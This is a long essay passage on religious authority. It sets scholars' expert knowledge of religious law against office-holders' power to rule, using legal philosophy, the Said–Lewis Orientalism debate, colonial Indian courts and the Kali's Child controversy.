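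Tyler Roberts makes a related objection to setting self-critical scholarship against authoritarian religion. In *Encountering Religion* (2013), he asks scholars to give up the opposition between secular and religious because it obscures how thoughtfully people engage with their world. But according to Grinnell College's announcement of the book, he wants humanistic interpretation to supplement social-scientific work, which leaves room for the kind of explanation McCutcheon wants. Roberts adds that those who interpret a culture help to make it. This gives McCutcheon more to worry about, because if professors help to shape a tradition by interpreting it, they have influence over people who never chose them.

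Thomas A. Lewis, an American philosopher of religion, offers the most direct defence of arguing about norms. His *On the role of normativity in religious studies* (2012) examines how claims about what is are entangled with claims about what ought to be, and he returned to the subject in a 2015 book. Syndicate's *why philosophy matters for the study of religion and vice versa* quotes his view that "normativity is pervasive, in history and philosophy as well as religious studies". He argues that since scholars cannot avoid norms, they should acknowledge and defend the ones they use.

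McCutcheon openly tells scholars what they ought to do. He told Kessler that he was not defending objectivity, and that he wanted colleagues to identify their professional standards and follow them. Lewis can reply that this, too, is a normative argument, conducted at a university and about religion. McCutcheon can rightly say that rules for scholars are easier to justify than rules for everybody, but that is a difference of degree.

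Lewis's condition for academic work is that "no assumptions, doctrines, or authorities are beyond questioning". Theologians who give reasons and accept challenges to them meet this condition, but anyone who ends the discussion by citing a pope or a scripture does not. The condition is reasonable for a university, but accepting it concedes a good deal to the critics, because many religious communities regard some authorities as final.

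### The answers a woman in Kingston might get

Suppose a woman from the Kingston congregation asks a scholar whether Christianity allows her to preach.

If a woman in Kingston asked whether she may preach, a strict critic would start with who forbids it. The First Letter to Timothy, which bears Paul's name, does not permit a woman to teach, though most historians think someone else wrote it. The men in Kingston who quote the letter keep the pulpit for themselves, while other churches have the same letter in their Bibles and ordain women. If she then asked which of them had Christianity right, the critic would decline to say. Learning that the rule has a history and opponents might change her mind about it, but would not answer her question.

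If a woman asked whether she could preach, a strict caretaker of the snake handlers' tradition would answer that scripture reserves preaching to men. Having learned the tradition from its preachers, the caretaker might not mention, or even know, that some of the women disagree. A caretaker of liberal Protestantism would tell her just as confidently that Christianity makes men and women spiritual equals. That answer excludes Punkin Brown from Christianity, much as Covington's book does by its end. She could act on either answer, but neither caretaker would have told her that the question was disputed.

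Orsi would probably ask what preaching meant to her and to the men who refused her. Omer might explain how the prohibition arose and then look for other resources in the tradition, such as Paul's statement in Galatians that in Christ there is neither male nor female. A scholar who followed Lewis could argue openly that this passage should govern the other one. The woman could then examine the scholar's reasons, so long as the scholar made clear which parts were history and which were argument. Even if they persuaded her, the men who ran the church in Kingston could still refuse to let her preach.

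## Knowing a religious law and having the authority to bind people by it

The men who run the church in Kingston may know less about the First Letter to Timothy than most New Testament scholars, but they decide who preaches there. R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education, introduced the usual terms for this difference in 1958. Someone who knows a subject well is *an authority* on it, and someone entitled by a set of rules to make decisions is *in authority*. A football referee is in authority on the pitch even if a retired player in the stands knows the rules better.

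Richard Friedman, an American political theorist, argued in 1973 that people defer differently to an authority and to a person in authority. They accept an authority's view because they think the expert knows something they don't, whereas they obey a person in authority even if they still think the decision was wrong. Friedman also observed that people put someone in authority when they cannot agree on the right answer but can agree on who should choose one.

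A respected rabbi usually has both kinds of authority, because the congregation that appointed him also thinks he knows the law. People have to ask which kind they are relying on only when one person has the learning and another holds the office.

### Accepting a rule and reporting one

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) against theories that reduce law to threats of punishment. Such theories fit what the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called the "bad man", who asks about the law only to stay out of trouble. They leave out people who take what Hart called the internal point of view and treat a rule as a standard for themselves and others.

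Hart called "You ought to take off your hat in church" an internal statement, one normally made by someone who accepts the rule. "Episcopalians accept a rule requiring men to take off their hats in church" is an external statement. It reports a fact about a group, and the speaker need not accept the rule. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, takes accepting a rule to mean intending to follow it, criticising people who break it, not objecting when others criticise them, and using words such as "ought" and "wrong" in that criticism.

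Shapiro mainly warns against confusing the internal point of view with an insider's point of view, since the bad man is an insider too. A teenager in an Orthodox Jewish family who keeps the Sabbath only so his father won't stop his allowance knows that way of life from within, but he does not take the internal point of view towards its rules. People can also accept a rule without thinking it morally right. Hart allowed that they might do so out of self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others do, and in Shapiro's example a judge may apply the law just to collect a salary. By the same reasoning, a priest who has lost his faith can go on applying church law conscientiously.

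### Advice from a point of view the adviser does not share

Some of what experts say about religious law fits neither of Hart's two kinds of statement. Joseph Raz, an Israeli legal philosopher who had studied under Hart, imagined an Orthodox Jew who knows little of his own law and asks a Catholic friend, an expert in rabbinic law, what he should do. Both understand the friend's answer to be what Orthodox Judaism requires, whatever the friend himself thinks the man ought to do. Raz called such an answer a detached statement.

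Suppose the Catholic is asked about a packet of sweets and says, "You mustn't eat those." A rabbi who said the same thing would also be expressing his acceptance of the dietary laws. The Catholic's advice also differs from the external statement that Orthodox Jews don't eat those sweets. If every Orthodox family in town had misread the label and was eating them, that statement would be false, but the Catholic would still be right.

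Much academic expertise on religious ethics consists of detached statements. Such statements allow an unbeliever to tell a believer what to do, provided both know which point of view the advice comes from. But Raz's example assumes that Orthodox Judaism has one answer to the man's question. If the rabbis disagree, the Catholic has to say whose view he is reporting, and his friend may not know whom to follow.

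### When to let someone else decide

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz set out the service conception of authority, which holds that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that a person has authority over someone who would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her by following that person's directives than by working things out for herself.

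Raz added a thesis of pre-emption, which holds that an authority's directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons rather than giving them one more reason to weigh. In his example, two people bring a dispute to an arbitrator, who should decide it on the reasons they give him. They can't then reopen the case with the same reasons, or there would have been no point in asking him. Owens observes in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that none of this needs a command. A patient who does what her doctor advises has let the doctor decide, although the doctor has ordered nothing.

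Critics have objected that the thesis gives too much authority to people who know a lot. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, objects that greater intelligence alone does not entitle anyone to give other people orders. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that helping people comply better with reasons is the wrong kind of reason for having authority over them. I may be foolish to ignore a good financial adviser, but I do her no wrong, and she has no claim on my obedience. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz granted that many people had found his account implausible and that it might look too thin, and he modified parts of it. He also limited it to cases where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself.

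Darwall's objection seems right about advisers. The thesis explains well why a sensible person would listen to a learned rabbi, but less well why his congregants owe him obedience that they do not owe an equally learned stranger.

### Belief on authority

Linda Zagzebski, an American philosopher of religion, extended Raz's account from action to belief in a 2012 book. She wanted to show that people who value their autonomy can still accept a teaching authority such as the Catholic Church. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) restates the main theses. When I take someone as an authority, the fact that the authority believes something replaces my other reasons for and against believing it. I am justified in doing this if I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work it out myself. In another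 version, I must judge that the resulting belief is more likely to survive my later reflection than one I try to work out myself.

She applies the second version to religious communities. A member has reason to accept their community's teachings and practical directives if they judge that the result will survive their own reflection better than anything they could reach on their own. In her account, even a satellite navigation system can be an authority for a driver, because it has better information about the roads. But she agrees with her critic Benjamin McMyler that trust between people adds something a device lacks.

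In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, Baril doubts that this works for morality and religion. Understanding one's own reasons on these subjects may be an important part of living well, so at least some people would do better, by Zagzebski's own standard, to work things out for themselves. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls Zagzebski's rule "Hobbesian" and argues that it has problematic results. For example, a woman who had spent years studying the rabbinic passages on dying would have to set aside everything she had learned as soon as a greater expert gave an opinion, even if he agreed with her.

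Another critic, the philosopher Tony Coady, pointed out to Zagzebski that the people who hold power in a religious institution may not be its wisest or holiest. She agreed that this was important, and wrote that when the powerful lead a community's reflection on its own structure, there is a strong bias towards keeping them in power. Her argument therefore supports deferring to whoever is wise, and to bishops only to the extent that they are wise.

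Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, thinks Zagzebski missed a difference between authority over action and authority over belief. A government that tells everyone to drive on the left creates a good reason to do so, even if nobody had one before. An expert cannot create a good reason for a belief just by asserting it. If she has no good reason for what she tells us, her word gives us only a misleading reason to believe it. Zagzebski agreed that the difference was real and interesting but denied that it damaged her account.

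### Settled and open norms

Keren's point makes it possible to say where experts and office-holders compete and where they do not. The argument has seven steps:

1. A norm is settled in a community when the people whose decisions its members recognise agree on the answer. It is open when they disagree or have not decided.
2. What they have agreed on is a fact, and anyone with enough training can find it out.
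3. On a settled norm, therefore, a competent expert and a competent office-holder should give the same answer. If they differ, at least one of them has made a mistake.
4. On an open norm, an expert can report the available answers and who defends them, and can argue that one is better than the rest.
5. Such an argument can only point adherents to reasons that existed already, while a recognised decision can give them a new one.
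6. Only a recognised decision, therefore, can close an open question for adherents.
7. Experts and office-holders therefore compete only over which questions are open.

Suppose a daughter must decide tonight whether to have her parent's ventilator switched off. One respected rabbi forbids it, and another permits it under certain conditions. A professor of Jewish law can report both opinions accurately without choosing between them. As Keren pointed out to Zagzebski, someone deciding what to believe can always suspend judgement. The daughter has no such option in deciding what to do, because the ventilator will be either on or off. Her own rabbi's ruling gives her a new reason to act, while the professor can record it as another opinion.

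Many jurists would deny that they give anyone new reasons to act, since they see themselves as finding out what God has already commanded. Their rulings can still carry authority, because in many legal traditions a layman who follows a qualified jurist's honest ruling has done his duty even if the jurist was mistaken. He has no such protection if he follows an equally honest professor.

Another objection comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that even hard cases usually have a right answer, which a judge finds by reading the law in its best light. An expert who agrees with him might say that the ventilator question is difficult but has a right answer, and that the rabbis on one side are wrong. Even if the expert is correct and persuades the daughter, the rabbis on the other side are still recognised and other families will still follow them, so the question is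 still open in the sense that matters for what those families must do.

Many of the bitterest disputes are about this last step. A rabbi might tell the family that Jewish law forbids withdrawal and the matter is closed, and a historian might then cite three respected rabbis who allowed it. The rabbi might reply that later authorities rejected those three opinions, so nobody may now rely on them. The historian can check whether later authorities did reject them. But whether a later rabbi may still rely on a rejected opinion depends on what Hart called a rule of recognition, the rule by which a system's officials identify what counts as law.

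The historian can describe such a rule as well as the rabbis can, but research can't supply one that the rabbis don't share. Zagzebski finds the same difficulty in her own church, where members disagree about some doctrines and may also disagree about which doctrines they must agree on to remain members.

### Cases that put pressure on the argument

If a jurist misreads the sources on a settled norm, the jurist is wrong, and a scholar with no standing in the religion can show it. It is harder to say what followers should do about the ruling. Raz thought that a directive can bind people despite a mistake, because those who check every directive before obeying it lose the benefit of having an authority. He left open whether clear mistakes are an exception, but he pointed out that a clear mistake need not be a large one. A sum of thirty numbers may be off by thousands without anyone noticing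 until they redo it. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that it is wrong. A ruling based on a verse that isn't in the Qur'an is clearly wrong in this way, whereas a misunderstanding of one medieval term might go unnoticed for centuries.

Khaled Abou El Fadl, a professor of Islamic law who draws on Friedman's distinction, judges a jurist's authority by how the jurist reached his conclusions. According to Search for Beauty's *On Authority in Islam*, he holds that authority depends on honesty, diligence, comprehensiveness, reasonableness and self-restraint. By this standard, a careful jurist may keep his authority despite an error, but one who hides contrary evidence loses it even if his conclusion is right. Outside scholars can help apply the standard, since they can often tell whether a jurist has left evidence out.

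An unbelieving scholar who knows more than any jurist is a harder case for Raz than for the argument about settled and open norms. On a settled question, the daughter can rely on this scholar as safely as on her rabbi, perhaps more so. On an open question, she might well comply better with Jewish law by following the scholar's opinion, and the normal justification thesis then seems to make the unbeliever her authority. Raz could reply that the reasons that apply to her include a duty to consult someone who lives under the same law, which the scholar does not. That reply seems fair, but it reintroduces recognition. She can also let the scholar decide for her, as Owens's patient does with the doctor. This ends her own uncertainty, but her brother and the burial society have no reason to accept the result.

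Followers sometimes ignore a cleric's rulings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes de facto authority, which a state has when people generally obey it and many think it has the right to rule, from normative authority. A cleric whom everyone ignores has no de facto authority, but the rulings may still be valid. Shapiro's example is jaywalking, which can be illegal in a city where everyone does it, because officials still accept the rule that makes the ban law.

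Hart's account of acceptance helps to distinguish kinds of disregard for a cleric's rule. If people who break the rule feel guilty, hide it from their parents and think the cleric is right to complain, they still accept the rule. If they are indifferent, they may have stopped accepting it while still accepting the cleric's right to rule on other things. Zagzebski thinks a Catholic can reject a particular teaching in this way, though someone who does so very often will come to doubt that the church is generally the better judge. At some point, the cleric's authority is only formal. A survey can help to locate that point, but counting the people who break a rule is not enough without evidence of how they regard breaking it.

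The argument is hardest to make for traditions in which learning itself confers authority, because being an authority and being in authority then seem to be the same thing. Berger (1993), in *Rabbinic Authority*, begins his analysis of the rabbis with scientists. A new theory gains authority only after the relevant experts have examined it, and its author becomes an expert by proving competence to them, sometimes only through several contributions. He calls this epistemic authority. A leading physicist has it without being appointed, and much the same is true of a posek, a rabbi whose decisions on Jewish law others follow.

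Even here, authority depends partly on recognition. A recluse who had mastered the whole Talmud would have no followers, and a secular professor with the same mastery might impress the rabbis without their accepting the professor's rulings. Physicists also ask only for belief, while people who consult a posek change what they eat and whom they marry. In his later book on the Talmudic sages, Berger concluded that no single theory fully grounds rabbinic authority as Jews have traditionally understood it. Where learning confers authority, then, experts and jurists remain distinct but are harder to separate. Research showing that a standard text is corrupt may persuade the jurists and change the law. There may also be no office that an outsider can look up, so an outsider has to ask learned people who else counts as learned.

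### What an outsider can obtain

A hospital board that consults a scholar of Jewish law can learn the settled norms and, on open questions, the range of answers, who defends each one and why. It can also ask for detached advice, such as what a follower of a particular rabbi should do about a treatment that rabbi has never discussed. But the scholar cannot give the board a decision that a Jewish family has to accept, and a scholar who presents a favourite answer as the Jewish one misleads the board.

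A rabbi can give the board an actual ruling and practical knowledge of how families in the congregation hear and use such rulings. But the ruling binds only people who recognise that rabbi, not the board or the Jewish family in the next room who follow someone else. His office also does not make him a reliable source on how earlier rabbis ruled, although his studies may.

A ruling also goes from being a decision to being information when an outsider passes it on. When the rabbi tells the daughter that she may let the doctors stop treatment, he has decided the matter for her. If the hospital prints his answer in a leaflet, or a company uses it to train a chatbot, the next reader learns only that a rabbi once permitted withdrawing treatment in a particular case. To work out what she herself must or may do, she would need to know whether the rabbi's authority extends to her and whether he would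 say the same about her father.

Neither adviser can declare a question closed on his word alone. If the rabbi says it is closed and the scholar says it isn't, the board can ask the rabbi which decision closed it and the scholar which recognised rabbis have since ruled otherwise. If they still disagree, the accurate guidance for the hospital is that Jewish authorities dispute whether the matter is settled, and that staff should ask each family whose rulings it follows.

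## The charge that Western scholarship remade the traditions it studied

Critics of Western scholarship on Asia and the Middle East argue that it changed the traditions it studied. A hospital board that asks a professor what Jewish law contains assumes that the professor's work has no such effect. The critics say that colonial governments used scholars' writings to rule, and that Muslims and Hindus then had to live with European accounts of their own traditions. Edward Said, a Palestinian-American professor of literature, made the best-known version of this case in *Orientalism* (1978). Before then, "Orientalist" had mostly meant a specialist in Asian languages and texts.

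### Abdel-Malek and Tibawi

Two Arab scholars had made much of the case in the 1960s. One was Anouar Abdel-Malek, a veteran of the Egyptian communist movement living in exile in France (Lockman, *Turmoil in the field*, 2012). In *Orientalism in Crisis* (1963), he complained that orientalists treated the people they studied as passive objects with a fixed essence, so that a "homo Arabicus" had a nature that history could not alter. He said they also preferred the past and studied Arabic as if it were a dead language, which he compared to explaining Sartre's French from medieval epics. In his account, they mostly ignored local scholars, who often could not get access to their own sources, and he cites one count of 140,000 Arabic manuscripts outside the Arab world. He still thought the field's contribution was fruitful, especially its catalogues and published texts.

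The Palestinian historian Tibawi, in *English-Speaking Orientalists*, traces the problem with Western scholarship on Islam to Christian polemic. In 1636 the authorities at Cambridge told the founder of their chair of Arabic that the subject would help the king's trade and, in God's good time, enlarge the church. The first professor planned a refutation of the Qur'an. Tibawi thought such prejudice had greatly diminished by his own day, but he objected that many orientalists, trained in languages rather than history, still asserted that Muhammad composed the Qur'an and based further judgements on that claim.

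His remedy was to state the Muslim view first and in full, then introduce any other view separately, so that readers could distinguish what Muslims believe from what the professor thinks. This is a less demanding standard than Wilfred Cantwell Smith's test, because Muslims need to recognise only the statement of their own view.

### Said's argument

Said used "Orientalism" for the academic study of the East, for a habit of dividing the world into East and West, and for the institutions through which Europeans ruled the East from the late eighteenth century. He thought the three supported one another.

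Said started from the premise that people made the division between Orient and Occident. He added that no scholar can fully escape the circumstances of his own life and society. British and French scholars belonged to societies that dominated the countries they studied, and they met little resistance from the people they described. Ideas that suited domination, such as an unchanging and backward East, could therefore pass between scholars, novelists and officials until nobody could write about the region without taking account of them. Said concluded that we learn more from Orientalism about European power than about the Orient.

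One of Edward Said's examples is Kuchuk Hanem, an Egyptian courtesan whom the novelist Gustave Flaubert met and wrote about. Flaubert, who was foreign, male and comparatively rich, told his readers in what way she was typically Oriental, and she never got to describe herself.

Said also made concessions that his admirers and opponents tend to forget. He denied that Orientalism was just a collection of lies and accepted that some of it was genuine scholarship. He wrote that knowledge can be less partial than the person who produces it. His subject was the consistency of European ideas about the East, and he said that his book had very little to contribute on what the East was really like. That limits what he could prove, because showing that a description is false requires comparing it with the thing described.

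### Lewis's reply and the German problem

Bernard Lewis, a Princeton historian of the Middle East whom Said had criticised in the book, replied four years later in *The Question of Orientalism* (Lewis, 1982). He asked readers to imagine Greek patriots who denounce classicists as enemies of Greece and insist that only Greeks may teach Greek history. He thought the campaign against orientalists was just as absurd.

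Lewis also objected on historical grounds that Europeans had studied Arabic for centuries before they ruled Arabs. Some of the best work came from Germany, which had no Arab empire, and Said had left the Germans out. A wish to dominate, he argued, could not explain why scholars laboured to decipher the monuments of long-dead civilisations. Said had discussed Edward Lane's book on the customs of modern Egyptians but had given almost no attention to Lane's great Arabic-English lexicon. Above all, Lewis complained, Said had hardly asked whether the orientalists' findings were correct.

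The New York Review of Books printed Said's answer in August 1982. He pointed out that modern orientalist scholarship had developed alongside the British and French empires and that specialists on Islam, unlike classicists, still advised governments with designs on the countries they studied. He had left out German scholars because he was writing about scholarship and the two main imperial powers, and he thought the Germans had elaborated an outlook taken from the French and British. Lewis replied that Arabic studies in Germany had begun as early as in France and earlier than in Britain.

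Lewis has the stronger argument on this point. If German scholars did equally good work when Germany had no empire in the Arab world, empire cannot explain the whole discipline. But Said could concede this and still be right about the British and French scholars whose work colonial officials used.

The most useful letter in the exchange came from Oleg Grabar, a historian of Islamic art at Harvard. He agreed with Lewis on nearly every point but thought Lewis had not explained why so many younger Muslim scholars found the attack convincing. He thought the reason was that experts on the Muslim past had too often claimed to explain the Muslim present. Nobody would explain contemporary France by the change from Romanesque to Gothic architecture. The same warning applies to a scholar who knows tenth-century legal manuals and is asked what Muslims now think about organ donation.

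### Bias and truth

Lewis and Said also quarrelled over *thawra*, the modern Arabic word for revolution. In an article on Islamic terms for revolution, Lewis had written that its root meant "to rise up (e.g. of a camel)" in classical Arabic. Said took this as a sexual insult to Arabs, and Lewis answered that he had followed the classical Arabic dictionaries. Said then made a better objection, that no modern speaker who talks of revolution is thinking of camels. Dictionaries can settle what the root once meant, and modern usage what the word means now, whether or not Lewis disliked Arabs.

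In *Orientalism and Its Critics*, Fred Halliday, an Irish scholar of international relations, asks scholars to make their values explicit and open them to reasoned criticism. He also argued that a wish to dominate people can be a motive for describing them accurately, just as a bank robber needs a good plan of the bank.

An invader who is wrong about roads or army barracks quickly finds out, but an official can believe for his whole career that Muslims are fatalists without meeting a test he would accept. Evidence of bias is therefore a good reason to check a scholar's work, and to look for questions nobody asked or people nobody consulted. Where checking is impossible, it is also a reason to trust the work less, though it cannot show that a particular statement is false.

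Some of Said's sharpest critics were Arabs. *Orientalism Polemics* names the Syrian philosopher Sadiq Jalal al-Azm among the secular thinkers who shaped the critical response to Said. Al-Azm noticed that Said traced Orientalism back to the Greeks, which made Europe seem to have an unchanging essence of its own. He also warned of an "Orientalism in reverse", in which Arab writers keep the division between East and West but declare the East superior. Hindu campaigners have since used arguments like Said's against American Indologists.

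Wael Hallaq, a historian of Islamic law at Columbia University, thinks Said did not go far enough. In *Restating Orientalism* (2018), he acknowledges his debt to Said but argues that Said blamed one discipline for a fault of modern knowledge in general. He thinks economics, law, business studies and the natural sciences all rest on the assumption that people may master nature and one another, and that Said's own secular humanism belongs to the same outlook. Hallaq wants the parts of academia that serve colonialism and modern capitalism to disappear eventually, but he does not condemn Orientalism entirely, because its scholars know traditions that he believes could teach modern people to restrain themselves.

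Hallaq's argument avoids the German problem, because scholars can share the outlook even if their country has no colonies, but it is much harder to test. Even if nearly all academic knowledge is compromised, readers still need a way to tell good studies of Islamic law from bad ones, and Hallaq's own research shows that one exists.

### Religious law in British India's courts

In India, officials put scholarship on religious law directly to use. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the East India Company the right to collect revenue in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, along with judicial duties. In 1772 Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal, drew up a plan for the courts that required judges to apply "the Laws of the Koran" to Muslims and those of the "Shaster" to Hindus in cases about inheritance, marriage, caste and other religious matters. "Shaster" meant the dharmashastras, Sanskrit treatises on duty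 and law. Maulvis (Muslim scholars) and Brahmin pandits were to explain the law in court, sign the report and help to pass the decree.

Hastings wanted to protect Indians from English law. But Jain (2023), in *Unintended consequences of early British attempts to administer “Gentoo” laws*, points out that earlier Muslim rulers had let Hindus follow their own laws without committing to enforce them. Once the British took on that duty, their judges had to know what Hindu law was. Even the list of religious subjects had an English model, since it resembled the matters that bishops' courts handled in England.

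Hastings next had eleven Brahmins compile a digest. Only two of them had written on the dharmashastras, because scholars in Bengal specialised in logic. One of the Brahmins explained the Sanskrit text in Bengali to a Muslim writer, who put it into Persian. Nathaniel Halhed, a Company official, translated the Persian into English and published it in 1776 as *A Code of Gentoo Laws* ("Gentoo" was the British word for Hindu). The code attributed the Mitakshara, a famous commentary, to a man called "Mirtekhara-Kar". European reviewers were more interested in Halhed's preface than in the laws, because the preface suggested that Hindu records were older than the Bible's chronology allowed.

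Even a better translation would have misled the judges, because they expected a code with one rule for each case, but the treatises and their commentaries often supported several answers.

William Jones, who became a judge in Calcutta in 1783, saw the faults in Halhed's code but blamed the pandits too. In a letter of 1785 he wrote that he could no longer bear to be "at the mercy of our pundits", who in his view made up the law when they could not find it. In 1786 two pandits of his court gave different opinions. The judges had an interpreter ask other pandits, then turned to Jones, who had been learning Sanskrit and had read several books of Hindu law. In 1788 Jones told the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, that judges who relied on native lawyers could never be sure the lawyers were not deceiving them.

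The British had some reason to worry about bribery. But the tradition allowed honest pandits to disagree, and a judge who expected a single answer might easily mistake their disagreement for fraud.

Jones's remedy was to translate the texts. His translation of the laws of Manu appeared in 1794. He wrote that Hindus believed Manu to be the oldest and holiest of legislators. Francis Ellis, an official in Madras, thought the translation had little practical value, because Indian jurists gave a text hardly any authority without a commentary that adapted it to later conditions. Another Madras official, James Nelson, surely exaggerated when he doubted that anyone in three southern towns had heard of Manu before Jones.

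Jones distrusted the pandits but still needed them. One of them, Jagannatha Tarkapanchanana, compiled the large digest that Jones had proposed to Cornwallis. The Pandit Project, a database of Indian scholarship, dates the digest to 1792 and records that Henry Colebrooke, a Company official, translated two of its nine sections for the courts. Muslim law went through a similar process. In 1791 Charles Hamilton published an English translation of the Hedaya, a twelfth-century manual of the Hanafi school. He worked from a Persian version instead of the original Arabic.

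British officials in India at first asked Hindu and Muslim jurists what the law was, then brought in scholars to check the jurists' answers. In 1864 the government abolished the posts of the Hindu and Muslim law officers. Judges, few of whom read Sanskrit or Arabic, then relied on translations, English textbooks and one another's earlier judgments.

In 1897 the Privy Council, the highest court of appeal for British India, heard a case about a Muslim widow's maintenance. It refused to interpret the Qur'an for itself against the express ruling of old and respected commentators. The judges were being modest, but their decision also stopped the law from changing, because the court no longer had a living mufti to consult who might have found grounds for a different ruling.

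Bernard Cohn, an American historian and anthropologist, concluded that the search for India's ancient law ended up giving India English law. English judges follow precedent, so a pandit's opinion about one family could become a rule for thousands of others. Judges also tended to prefer Sanskrit texts to caste and regional customs. The Privy Council ruled in 1868 that clear proof of custom outweighed a written text, but families had to produce that proof. Hallaq and other historians of Muslim law make a related complaint about the Hedaya. Students in Muslim schools had read it with a teacher and later commentaries, but the English translation looked like a statute.

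Indians were victims of this process, but some also contributed to it. Some historians think that local jurists had advised the Company to look for Hindu law in the dharmashastras. In 1937 Muslim organisations supported an act that replaced custom with Islamic law in many family matters. By then, many believers wanted a law drawn from texts. A scholar's description can be wrong when written but become accurate once courts enforce it and people grow up under it, which makes it hard for a later outsider to see that anything has changed.

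### The "closing of the gate of ijtihad"

Academic research has also corrected academic mistakes, including one about *ijtihad*, the effort of a qualified Muslim jurist (a mujtahid) to derive a ruling from the sources. Joseph Schacht, a leading Western historian of Islamic law, wrote in 1964 that by about the year 900 jurists had come to agree that the essential questions were settled and that nobody was qualified for independent reasoning any longer. Historians called this the closing of the gate of ijtihad. The idea fitted the picture of a stagnant East, but many Muslim reformers also accepted it because they wanted to revive ijtihad.

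In "Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?" (1984), Hallaq went through legal works from the tenth century onwards in chronological order and found no mention of a closed gate before about 1100. Legal theorists went on treating ijtihad as a duty for those qualified to perform it, and jurists continued to use it in developing the law. When some writers later argued that mujtahids had died out, others denied it. As late as the fifteenth century, the Egyptian scholar al-Suyuti claimed to be a mujtahid. Hallaq concluded that this dispute was evidence against a consensus that the gate had closed.

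Some later historians think that Hallaq overstated his case. Most jurists after the tenth century worked within an established school and did not claim the independence of its founder, so the dispute is partly about how much independence the word *ijtihad* implies. But Schacht's claim of a general agreement around 900 has not regained acceptance. Said still wrote in his 2003 preface that the gradual disappearance of ijtihad was a cultural disaster "of our time".

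Colonial prejudice may help to explain why Western scholars so readily believed that the gate of ijtihad, or independent legal reasoning, had closed. Proving them wrong required Arabic texts of known date. Smith's test, which asks whether believers accept a scholar's account of their religion, would not have caught the mistake, because the reformers would have endorsed it.

### Whether "world religions" is a Western scheme

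Another version of the critique concerns the categories scholars use. Jonathan Z. Smith, an American historian of religions, wrote in 1982, "Religion is solely the creation of the scholar's study." He meant that scholars group activities such as prayer and fasting together as religion for their own purposes of comparison, not that people don't pray or fast.

Wilfred Cantwell Smith argued in 1962 that before the seventeenth century the Latin word *religio* and its descendants mostly meant something like piety. Europeans then began to use "religion" for a system of belief, of which there could be several, and outsiders coined names such as "Hinduism" and "Buddhism". He predicted that these names might disappear from serious writing within twenty-five years.

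Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of European thought, argues in *The Invention of World Religions* (2005) that the modern list of world religions preserved the old assumption of European superiority in pluralist language. Europeans had long sorted humanity into Christians, Jews, Muslims and everyone else, whom they called heathens or idolaters. During the nineteenth century, scholars began to replace this scheme with the ten or so "world religions" that students still learn. Scholars who divided languages into Aryan and Semitic families often divided religions the same way. Buddhism, which many Europeans knew mainly from ancient texts, gained a reputation as a universal religion. Islam came to be seen as a narrow Arab creed, although most Muslims were not Arabs. The Dutch theologian Abraham Kuenen argued in 1882 that Islam was not truly universal.

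Anyone could dispute Kuenen's claim by pointing to Muslims in Java, but the list itself is harder to call true or false. In *‘Religion’ and the Academic Study of Religions*, Will Sweetman, a historian of European writing on Hinduism, compares such categories to maps. Every map leaves things out, and a map of the East India Company's territories is no use for finding temples. He also argues that a concept's Western origin is no objection to it. In eighteenth-century Japan, Tominaga Nakamoto developed a critical, historical study of religions without any knowledge of the European Enlightenment.

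The comparison works well for scholars, who can choose another map, but less well for people who have to live by one. British officials who wanted to ban sati, the burning of widows, thought they first had to decide whether it was a religious practice. Sweetman notes that they never did, and banned it on the ground that the most authoritative texts did not require it. In independent India, the Hindu Marriage Act of 1955 also applies to Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs, so a Sikh couple can go to court under it even if scholars teach Sikhism as a separate religion.

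## Hindu practitioners against Western scholars of Hinduism

Arguments like Said's reached a new audience when large numbers of educated Hindus settled in the United States. *Mythology Wars* (Taylor 2011) notes that the country's Indian population grew from about 400,000 in 1980 to 1.7 million in 2000. The internet also let engineers and businesspeople read what professors of religion had written about their gods. Their longest dispute was over *Kali's Child* (1995), the first book by the American scholar Jeffrey Kripal.

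Kripal wrote about Ramakrishna (1836–86), a priest of the goddess Kali near Calcutta who fell into ecstatic trances. His disciple Vivekananda founded the Ramakrishna Mission in 1897. Its monks present Ramakrishna's teaching as a form of Vedanta, a philosophy in which one divine reality lies behind everything, and many followers revere Ramakrishna as an incarnation of God.

In *Kali's Child*, Kripal argued that the saint Ramakrishna's visions came from erotic energies he "neither fully accepted nor understood". He read these energies as homoerotic and Ramakrishna as an unwilling follower of Tantra, a tradition whose rituals can include sex, meat and alcohol. Kripal relied on what he called the "secret talk" in the *Kathamrita*, a disciple's Bengali record of Ramakrishna's conversations, and he accused the Ramakrishna Order of hiding embarrassing sources. The book began as a doctoral thesis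 under Wendy Doniger, a historian of religions at Chicago, and won a prize from the American Academy of Religion.

Few Indians could get hold of Jeffrey Kripal's *Kali's Child*. Electrostani's *Rhetorical Suggestions for the anti-Hinduism Studies crowd* (2004) quotes Kripal's estimate that no more than a hundred copies had ever sold in India. In January 1997 *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, ran a furious review of the book by Narasingha Sil, a Bengali historian who had himself written a psychoanalytic study of Ramakrishna. The editors printed 38 letters and then closed the subject. Two attempts to have Parliament ban the book failed, and Kripal received death threats.

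### Tyagananda's list

Swami Tyagananda, a monk of the Ramakrishna Order, moved to Boston in 1998 and became a Hindu chaplain at Harvard. There he found that Kripal's book shaped how American academics discussed his order's founder. Tyagananda's *Kali's Child Revisited* (2000) checks the book against its Bengali sources in well over a hundred numbered notes. Scholars received copies at the academy's meeting that year. In December, Hinduism Today (2000) announced that the Infinity Foundation, a Hindu organisation in New Jersey, had put the text online.

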